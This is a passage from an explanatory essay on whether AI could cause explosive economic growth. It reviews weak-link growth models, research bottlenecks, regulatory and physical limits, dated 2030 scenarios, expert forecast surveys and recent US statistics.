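Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital replaces labour, and the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite run from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, which σ leaves out. They also point to the share of income that computers earn in American business. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has kept growing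 enormously. We would expect the share to fall if σ is below 1, though the earlier rise shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for a while.

The formula also assumes that workers whose tasks become free do nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume instead that all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. If a fraction f of tasks remains, output then rises by a factor of

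f^(−1/(1−σ)).

With a tenth of the tasks left to automate and σ = 0.5, output rises tenfold if workers and machines stay where they are, and 100-fold if they move to the remaining tasks, because each of those tasks then gets ten times as many of them. The tenfold figure is more realistic for the first few years, since a programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician. Over several decades the 100-fold figure is probably closer, although it ignores the cost of retraining and assumes that everyone is equally good at the remaining tasks.

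### How much of past growth came from automation

Weak links should have slowed earlier automation too, so Jones and Tonetti first measure how automation affected growth in the past. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. Both cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task faster than people would have.

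Growth in total factor productivity is therefore the sum of two parts. The first combines people's improvement at their tasks with other sources, such as better products. The second is capital's share of income multiplied by the gap between how fast machines improve and how fast people do. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate

−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 percent a year.

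Machines thus improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and almost all productivity growth came from this gap. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector examined, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then. Machines would still have improved, but on a fixed set of tasks that mattered less and less.

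To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports a gap of 5 points and attributes only about half of growth to automation.

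### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, in line with Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy.

In the first simulation in the March 2026 version, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on a steady trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if every task can eventually be automated. Jones's slides from May include newer simulations. Growth in the historical case still rises only from 2 to about 3 percent over many decades, while in the fast case it starts at 4.7 percent and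 keeps rising. That starting rate is more than double the long-run American trend, so the fast case already assumes a sharp break with the past.

Growth explodes in both simulations if machines eventually do every task. But if people always keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

They also consider an intermediate case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The outcome then depends on the strength of the feedback loop, Φ. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

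Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. Φ is 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. In the historical case it is 0.95, so with population growth of 1 percent, the economy is heading for growth of 19 percent a year. It approaches that rate so slowly that little changes for decades.

In this intermediate case, a tiny change in the data could turn the historical simulation from steady growth into an explosion. Jones and Tonetti give a rough rule that Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × the automation rate) / 3, with the rate in percent a year. Φ passes 1 when firms automate 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and the estimated historical rate is 1.7 percent. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is much more robust than any prediction about the eventual outcome.

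### How fast the last tasks could go

Critics of these simulations mostly accept that weak links matter, but expect AI to remove them faster. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey notes that nothing in the model is particular to AI. New ideas improve machines at all tasks together, so researchers can't target the tasks that hold output back, even though those would be the most profitable to automate. AI might also make researchers better at choosing and combining ideas, which would change parameters that the model holds fixed.

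Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that grows with investment in AI, to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model already lets machines replace people completely at a task once the machines are good enough, so digital workers would speed up growth mainly by becoming good at many human tasks at once. Coey adds that people and AI might do the bottleneck tasks together. A nurse with a good AI assistant could then improve by much more than the 0.5 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

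A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor responds to a newer version of the paper, in which σ is 0.2 and growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because they predict that around 2030 robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. Human labour would then no longer be the bottleneck, and its elasticity would stop mattering. Energy might become the next limit. The post describes the disagreement well but gives little evidence for the date. It cites AI's rapid progress on computer-based tests and argues that this will carry over to physical work, where engineers also have to build and maintain the hardware.

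Much of the dispute depends on how the remaining human tasks are automated. According to the ChatGPT estimates, people still did 67 percent of tasks in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023, a fall of about 1.7 percent a year. At this pace the remaining share halves every 40 years, so about 10 percent would be left in 2060. Erdil and Besiroglu instead consider automating a constant number of tasks each year, such as 1 percent of the original total, which would automate every task by a definite date. The table compares the two patterns using their formula with σ = 0.5, where output grows twice as fast as the remaining share shrinks.

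| Share of tasks people still do | Growth if 1% of the original tasks go each year | Growth if 1.7% of the remaining tasks go each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.4% |

If a constant number of tasks is automated each year, growth is unremarkable for decades and then becomes explosive, because automating each of the last tasks removes a large part of what still limits output. This pattern is more extreme when weak links limit output more strongly. Slow growth during the early stages of automation is therefore poor evidence against an explosion later. However, the historical estimates, which are weak, fit better with automating a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year than a constant number.

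Costs can also slow the spread of AI to tasks it can already do. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where a firm has to pay to train a system before using it, so large firms adopt it first. The model predicts that by 2035 automation will reach 23 percent of firms, which account for 60 percent of employment. As automation proceeds, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, so weak links would limit growth more over time. Computer vision is only one technology, though, and systems that do many jobs without separate training would avoid much of this cost.

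### Limits inside research

Research also has bottlenecks. In a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu (*The Great Inflection*), the economist Matt Clancy describes a model in which every step of inventing something is essential, from forming a theory to manufacturing the product. Handing half the steps to very fast machines does not speed up invention if the people who did them stay idle. If those people retrain and take on the other steps, invention goes twice as fast. If machines take over 1 percent of the steps each year, but each step also needs 1 percent more work because ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent.

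Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI accelerates a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back. For example, under the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5, if AI does tasks that account for 80 percent of research costs and makes them ten times as productive, research goes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6 times as fast. Making AI a thousand times as productive at the same tasks raises this only to about 5 times, while extending the tenfold gain to 90 percent of the work raises it to 5.3 times. Past a certain point, research speeds up more when AI takes on more of the work than when it gets better at the work it already does.

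Testing may be the slow part of science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a new "validation bottleneck" and calls validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. A backlog of untested hypotheses need not slow discovery, since scientists with more hypotheses can choose better ones to test. But each further increase in hypotheses would probably add less than the one before.

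This bottleneck is much weaker in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

Faster progress in mathematics would not necessarily raise economic growth, because a proof adds to output only after someone finds a use for it and builds something. Drug research is harder to speed up, because even a good hypothesis has to be tested by giving patients the drug and waiting to see what happens.

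### How many researchers can work at once

The idea production function sets no limit on the speed of research, given enough researchers. With λ = 0.8, a billion times as many researchers would make progress about 16 million times faster, so a year's progress would take two seconds. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

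Two things limit parallel work in AI research. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones. For example, more chips allow more training runs at once but do not necessarily make each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology". In the model, whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once, limits effective research input.

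The software loop from the previous section gives a rough idea of what this could do. With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and efficiency initially tripling every year, the blow-up takes about 3 years. If the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises only as the power p of software efficiency, and this limit binds from the start, the feedback exponent becomes λp − β.

| Power p | Feedback exponent B | Result |
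|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Blow-up after about 3 years |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | Blow-up after about 15 years |
| 0.625 | 0 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Growth slows down |

Trammell likewise finds that an explosion may proceed as before, happen more slowly or not happen at all, depending on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Nobody has measured this well, and past data aren't enough to settle it because there were rarely enough researchers for the limit on parallel work to matter. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

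AIs have some advantages over human researchers. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share all their code and records, so automation might cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Each AI might also become more intelligent, which could speed up research without more parallel work. But identical copies make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

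Besiroglu thinks parallel work can replace a lot of waiting. Instead of launching one rocket, watching it blow up and launching a new design a year later, engineers could launch a hundred designs almost at once. This would be wasteful but worthwhile if experiments were the main bottleneck. Parallel work helps less when the second experiment depends on the result of the first. Better simulations could also make some experiments unnecessary. Clancy considers much of this speculative.

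### Regulation and physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth. Those based on slow automation, regulation and shortages of physical inputs seem especially strong, but they judge each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

They argue that automation would have to be extremely slow to hold growth down. If full automation eventually raises output 10,000-fold and the gain is spread evenly over 80 years, growth averages only 12 percent a year. But the studies they reviewed suggest that AI will take at most 30 to 40 years to go from its first large economic effects to full automation. Those studies estimate how much computing power automation will need, so they could miss other kinds of obstacles.

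Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to do certain jobs, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades, while better algorithms and chips made AI cheaper to train and so harder to control. Governments would also fear falling behind rival countries. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machines, but people smuggled machines and blueprints out.

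England's failure is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to keep from other countries, but weaker evidence about rules on using it at home. Clancy lists many such rules in the United States, including drug trials, planning permission, environmental reviews and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. None of them would stop AI research, but together they could delay the use of its results in much of the economy for years.

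The physical argument is that land, energy or machines will run short. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up. Output could therefore rise roughly 100-fold without more efficient use of resources, which would take less than 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. This estimate ignores engineering and political limits, and people would object to covering every field with solar panels, so the practical room for growth is smaller. But it would have to be much smaller to rule out a decade of explosive growth.

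It is less certain that people could build factories and power stations fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and once reached about 15 percent, so explosive growth needs only twice the highest rate on record. But China was mostly adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, while an economy at the frontier would also have to invent it. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, based on counting the demographic transition as the one bottleneck in the roughly 30-fold acceleration since the farming era. A single case is weak evidence, and they settle on a lower probability after considering specific resources.

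### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI in different places, rather than any single obstacle to prevent explosive growth. Crops take time to grow. Many jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. People may want human teachers, musicians and judges. Rival advertisers or political parties might use AI mainly to cancel out one another's efforts. Clancy gave explosive growth a 10 to 20 percent chance if AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu gave it 65 percent. Besiroglu defined it as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, or roughly 20 percent a year, for at least a decade.

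Besiroglu replied that a few remaining human tasks would not stop growth from accelerating. Even if AI could never do 25 percent of tasks, he thought automating the rest might raise output by a factor of 10 to 100. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an increase of that size requires a σ of about 0.4 to 0.7. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output rises only about sevenfold. Clancy and Besiroglu therefore disagree partly about the value of σ, which economists can try to measure.

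Besiroglu also argued that firms would concentrate on automating whatever held growth back, since that would be most profitable. Clancy answered that this has always been true. Wages and research spending rose throughout the twentieth century, and firms automated much work, but growth stayed at 2 percent. Besiroglu's best reply is that earlier inventors had to design a new machine for each narrow job, whereas one AI system might learn many jobs at once. If so, the historical pace of automation is a poor guide to the future, though it will remain the best one available until AI visibly takes over jobs in this way.

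Demand is another possible limit. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that keeps getting better at making pizza until people have had enough and want hamburgers. Ideas about pizza may not help much with hamburgers, so rapid progress in one business does not necessarily raise growth in the whole economy. Clancy makes a similar point about industries with explosive progress, whose products become cheap and end up making up little of GDP. This is the weak-links effect again, and it weakens as AI gets better at everything people might want instead. The foundation expects a temporary burst of faster growth, but not 30 percent a year for long.

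### Delays and caps

A delay can prevent explosive growth by spreading the same total gain over more years, but a high enough cap can still allow it. The table shows how quickly the economy would have to achieve a given gain for growth to average 30 percent a year.

| Total gain in output | Where the figure comes from | Longest possible transition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 95% of the economy automated, σ = 0.3, no retraining | 5 years |
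| 10-fold | 90% automated, σ = 0.5, no retraining | 9 years |
| 100-fold | 90% automated, σ = 0.5, freed workers and machines move | 18 years |
| 10,000-fold | Erdil and Besiroglu's example of full automation | 35 years |

Licensing rules, slow construction and missing training data would mostly delay growth, because people can change a law, build a power station or record how somebody does a job. A preference for human judges or live musicians could last forever, as could limits on land, so these could cap growth. Whether an obstacle is a delay or a cap can depend on how long it lasts. A rule that a doctor must approve each prescription is a delay if it is repealed after ten years, but it could be a cap if voters never give it up.

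Besiroglu argues that tasks that are hard to automate can even make growth more explosive eventually. Machines keep improving while the last human tasks hold output down, so the accumulated gains arrive together when those tasks are automated. This follows from the model only if the last tasks are automated quickly. If they were automated one at a time over a century, the gains would also take a century to arrive.

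Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers sooner, since damaging a single link can be very harmful. For example, somebody could use AI to attack the financial system long before AI had automated enough work to raise growth noticeably.

It may take a very long time to tell from growth statistics whether there is a cap. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the historical pattern, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 percent of tasks follow nearly the same path for the next 75 years. Direct records of which tasks people still do would be more useful. If the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking by about 2 percent a year, growth should stay moderate for decades. If the number of those tasks instead starts to fall by the same amount every year, it would be possible to calculate when human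 bottlenecks will end.

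## Dated forecasts and what the statistics show so far

Few growth models predict when an acceleration would begin, which makes them hard to check against events. Some forecasts from 2026 do give dates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published in September, has the most detailed ones. It describes the American economy in 2030 after modest, substantial or extreme change from AI, with growth reaching 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year, compared with 2 percent without AI. The paper attaches no probabilities to these scenarios. Co-author Peter McCrory stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they are "not predetermined".

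### Three scenarios for 2030

In the model, AI can help with or take over tasks in office, professional, managerial and sales work, but not physical work. Its effect on productivity depends on three numbers. The first, m, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by pay. The second, d, is how much of that work people actually do with AI. The third, a, is the productivity gain on each piece of work, expressed as a logarithm. Total factor productivity then rises by roughly

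0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
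| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Faster idea production plays almost no part in these results. The model uses a semi-endogenous growth law with λ = 1 and β of about 2.9, and research receives a fixed share of GDP. In the extreme scenario, the larger economy's extra research spending would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but it raises it by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues also leave out any feedback from new ideas to automation, so their model cannot produce hyperbolic growth, and they call the effect on innovation a likely lower bound. Growth still reaches 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario because firms hand nearly a third of all work to AI within a few years.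 With slower AI adoption, the same growth law gives 2.4 percent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar calculation in 2024 with much lower numbers. He found that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). He thought most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value or could not yet be automated reliably. That comes to about 0.7 percent over ten years, which the modest scenario reaches by 2030. If the mid-2026 figures in the table are right, AI has already raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent, a third to a half of Acemoglu's ten-year total. His estimate is still a useful benchmark for slow adoption, but it reflects what AI could do in 2024.

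### The case against double-digit growth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more, both well above the substantial scenario. Moll and Imas (2026) respond to these predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Ben Moll is an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, though both write in a personal capacity. They think that AI's capabilities are already exploding and will continue to, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which they present as neither a forecast nor a ceiling.

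Their first argument is that people should think about levels before growth rates. Somebody who expects Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average about 6 percent for the next ten to reach the same level. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make Americans ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

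This is a good check on careless predictions, but it relies on intuition about what level of income is plausible. That intuition would have been badly wrong about China, where growth of 10 percent a year multiplied output about elevenfold in 25 years. China was catching up with richer countries, but its record shows that a level that seems absurd in advance can still be reached.

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion if machines replace workers. They argue that such a result depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

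- Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the automated products, instead of shifting to things that machines can't supply.
- Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

Double-digit growth does not require the fifth assumption. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with hardly any contribution from research, so rapid automation alone can be enough, at least for a while. The fifth assumption matters much more for whether such growth would last.

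The extreme scenario in the model of Korinek and colleagues assumes a very large investment. In the model, the country's capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and in this scenario it ends up 56 percent larger than without AI. The extra capital is worth more than twice the GDP of 2024, and building it by 2030 would take about half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. By comparison, five of the largest technology companies are on course to invest about 2.4 percent of American GDP in 2026. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that AI companies can raise money worldwide and build computing capacity within a year or two. Without the extra capital, output would rise by only about 13 percent, the gain in total factor productivity, instead of 32 percent.

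Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, defends critics of the second assumption in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a response to the Anthropic scenarios. She notes that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although the economy depends on both. Both became so cheap that their shares of spending shrank, which is the weak-links effect again. The Anthropic model already allows for this effect by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so Coyle's point is a reason to lower the forecasts only if substitution is even harder than that.

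Parekh (2026), in *'Not So Fast' in AI*, welcomed Moll and Imas's arithmetic the day after they published it. The best counter-argument is in an older work, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. It describes simulations in which growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In Moll and Imas's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work and growth is 15 percent. The two models are close enough that the main question for this decade is how soon AI will do a third of all work.

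Moll and Imas have also bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would lose under the extreme scenario, but they would still win if growth peaked at 10 or 12 percent, even though that would prove their post wrong.

### What technologists and economists disagree about

In *Forecasts of AI growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham sorts published predictions into those of AI insiders and those of economists and institutions. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists expect AI to raise growth by less than 3 percent a year, while the insiders expect much more, up to 30 percent. But Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes simulations by two economists, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth rises to about 18 percent a year if AI automates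 all work within 20 years.

Cunningham thinks the two groups differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast economic growth, first based on their own expectations about AI and then under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory.

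The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median economist expected American growth of 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and even in that scenario their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5 percent. Their uncertainty was large, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

People's growth forecasts did not converge when they all assumed the same AI, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about something else. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) points out that only 5.2 percent of the variance was between scenarios and the rest was within them. Forecasts also differed much less between the groups than within each group. The survey closed before most of the AI advances of 2026, which are a reason to raise the 14 percent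 but don't show how fast an economy with such AI would grow.

Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about adoption. The survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or social norms could delay its use. In the Anthropic formula, if people used AI for 10 percent of the suitable work in the extreme scenario instead of 60 percent, the productivity gain would be 2.4 percent instead of about 14 percent. A person could therefore expect extremely capable AI by 2030 and ordinary growth that year without holding an unusual theory of growth.

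Slow adoption explains the 2050 forecast less well, because AI would have surpassed people at most tasks 20 years earlier. Annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent would make the economy 25 percent larger by then. Under the weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.3 and no retraining, automating about 40 percent of the economy would produce that gain. The median economist therefore expects AI to remain unused in much of the economy, expects other forces to slow growth, or gives the steady historical trend a lot of weight.

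The economists gave all of these reasons in their written explanations, citing the decades of delay with electricity and computers, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That argument relies on the 2 percent growth law. Like the argument from the great inventions of the past, its strength depends on whether machines that replace people resemble tools that helped them.

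Debate has done little to reduce the disagreement. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked 89 top forecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median answer was 5 percent among the forecasters and 25 percent among the experts. The participants then exchanged arguments, with rewards for clear explanations and for predicting the other side's answers. Afterward, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours considering one another's arguments, and their views did not converge either.

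The sceptic in Asterisk's 2023 debate concludes that all the arguments are weak and that people's starting beliefs therefore determine what they conclude. Jones and Tonetti's model, for instance, gives either explosive growth or business as usual, depending on the assumptions. Differences in starting beliefs can persist even when people respond correctly to the same evidence. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely if very fast growth is coming as if it is not. It should raise one person's probability of very fast growth from 2.5 to about 5 percent and another's from 25 to 40 percent, which widens the gap between them. The evidence would have to be 13 times as likely under very fast growth to bring the first person to 25 percent.

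Forecasts for the next few years differ mostly because of their assumptions about AI's capabilities and how quickly firms will use them. Growth laws matter more for later decades, when they determine whether a burst of growth fades, continues or speeds up. They also affect how much evidence a person needs before expecting AI to accelerate growth. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs much stronger evidence than someone who starts from the longer history of accelerating growth.

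### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's starting beliefs. He asked which changes should appear in economic statistics as growth begins to explode, and whether they were happening.

Growth could accelerate if spending shifts toward products whose productivity is rising quickly. Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information products and 1 percent in everything else. If information products make up 5 percent of spending, average productivity growth is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1, or about 1.5 percent. If they made up half of spending, it would be 5.5 percent. Whether their share rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly people respond to changes in relative prices. With an elasticity of 1.5, the share rises from 5 to 50 percent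 in about 65 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share roughly halves every 15 years, and average growth falls towards 1 percent.

Growth could also accelerate if firms can easily replace workers with computers and computers keep getting cheaper. Capital would then take a growing share of income until labour hardly limited output. Before that point, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and computers and software should become a larger part of capital.

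Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were negative. Capital's share of income and the information share of capital were rising, but so slowly that any singularity was many decades away. His data ended before generative AI, so the tests are worth repeating.

| Expected sign | Recent American evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | No |
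| Capital takes more of national income | Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | Five large technology companies are investing about 2.4% of GDP, up from 0.8% in 2024 | Too early to tell |
| Computers become a larger part of capital | The AI boom points this way, but computers' share of business income had fallen before it | Mixed |
| Spending shifts to information products | AI made up less than 1% of GDP in 2025 | Too early to tell |

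The productivity figure, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, is at the low end of its range over the past two years and below the growth of nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* adds that the recent improvement in productivity began well before most people used AI, so something else probably started it.

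Labour's falling share of income is the clearest positive result. According to the International Business Times, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of national income. But labour's share was already declining in the 1980s, and higher profits can reduce it without any automation. The speed of the decline would be more informative than the level. In the substantial scenario, labour's share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as in the four decades after 1980.

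The capital stock is a slow indicator because it is so large compared with a year's investment. If the nation's capital is worth 3.5 years of GDP, investing 2.4 percent of GDP adds only 0.7 percent to it in a year, and computer chips soon lose that value because they wear out or become obsolete quickly.

We would expect these results under any of the three Anthropic scenarios. All three start from the same mid-2026 measurements, when AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work, and they diverge almost entirely after 2027. Today's statistics are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but very weak evidence about 2030. If AI were doing 12 percent of the work and productivity growth were still 2 percent, that would be strong evidence against the substantial scenario.

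### Why an investment boom is different from faster ideas

The government's revised estimate is that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output rose by about 1.1 percent during the quarter, which would amount to 4.3 percent if that pace continued for a year. The government raised its estimate partly because of business investment in AI and partly because of consumer spending.

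Statisticians count investment in GDP when companies make it, whether or not it turns out to be useful. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract $6 billion for the imports, and GDP rises by $4 billion.

Economists can disagree widely about how much AI contributes to growth, partly because they treat imports differently. Gross investment can be very large even when only a small part of what it buys is produced in the United States. The blog post *The Lag* contrasts two assessments of 2025. In figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, AI-related investment accounted for 39 percent of growth in the first nine months. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put its contribution over the year at "basically zero".

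An investment boom also raises growth only while investment is rising. The five companies' investment is on course to rise from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 2.4 percent in 2026. That would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth, before subtracting imports and facilities abroad. If they invest 2.4 percent of GDP again in 2027, they will build slightly more than in 2026 but add almost nothing to growth. If they cut back, they will reduce growth.

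International Monetary Fund (IMF) spokeswoman Julie Kozack called the AI boom a "positive demand shock", meaning that companies are buying more (IANS, *AI boom gives global growth lift*). The fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, credits AI spending with keeping world growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Neither statement implies that researchers are finding ideas faster, which would eventually show up as faster growth in total factor productivity.

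The boom could still speed up the discovery of new ideas, since some of the new computers will run AI systems that do research. National accounts would probably be slow to show this. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the costs of training large models and preparing data as current expenses instead of investment. GDP can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution by including huge spending on buildings and equipment, while missing some of the later benefits to productivity. This resembles the mismeasurement that Syverson and colleagues found for earlier technologies.

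A rise in productivity growth would not show whether the faster rate would last, either. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, a useful product, and with the microscope, a research tool. Both would initially look the same in the statistics. Once adoption was nearly complete, growth would return to its old rate if AI were like the light bulb, but stay higher if it were like the microscope.

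### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures what people pay for, so it can miss most of the benefit when something useful becomes very cheap. Coyle cites Nordhaus's best-known example, the price of light. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. People bought far more light, but they did not spend thousands of times as much on it.

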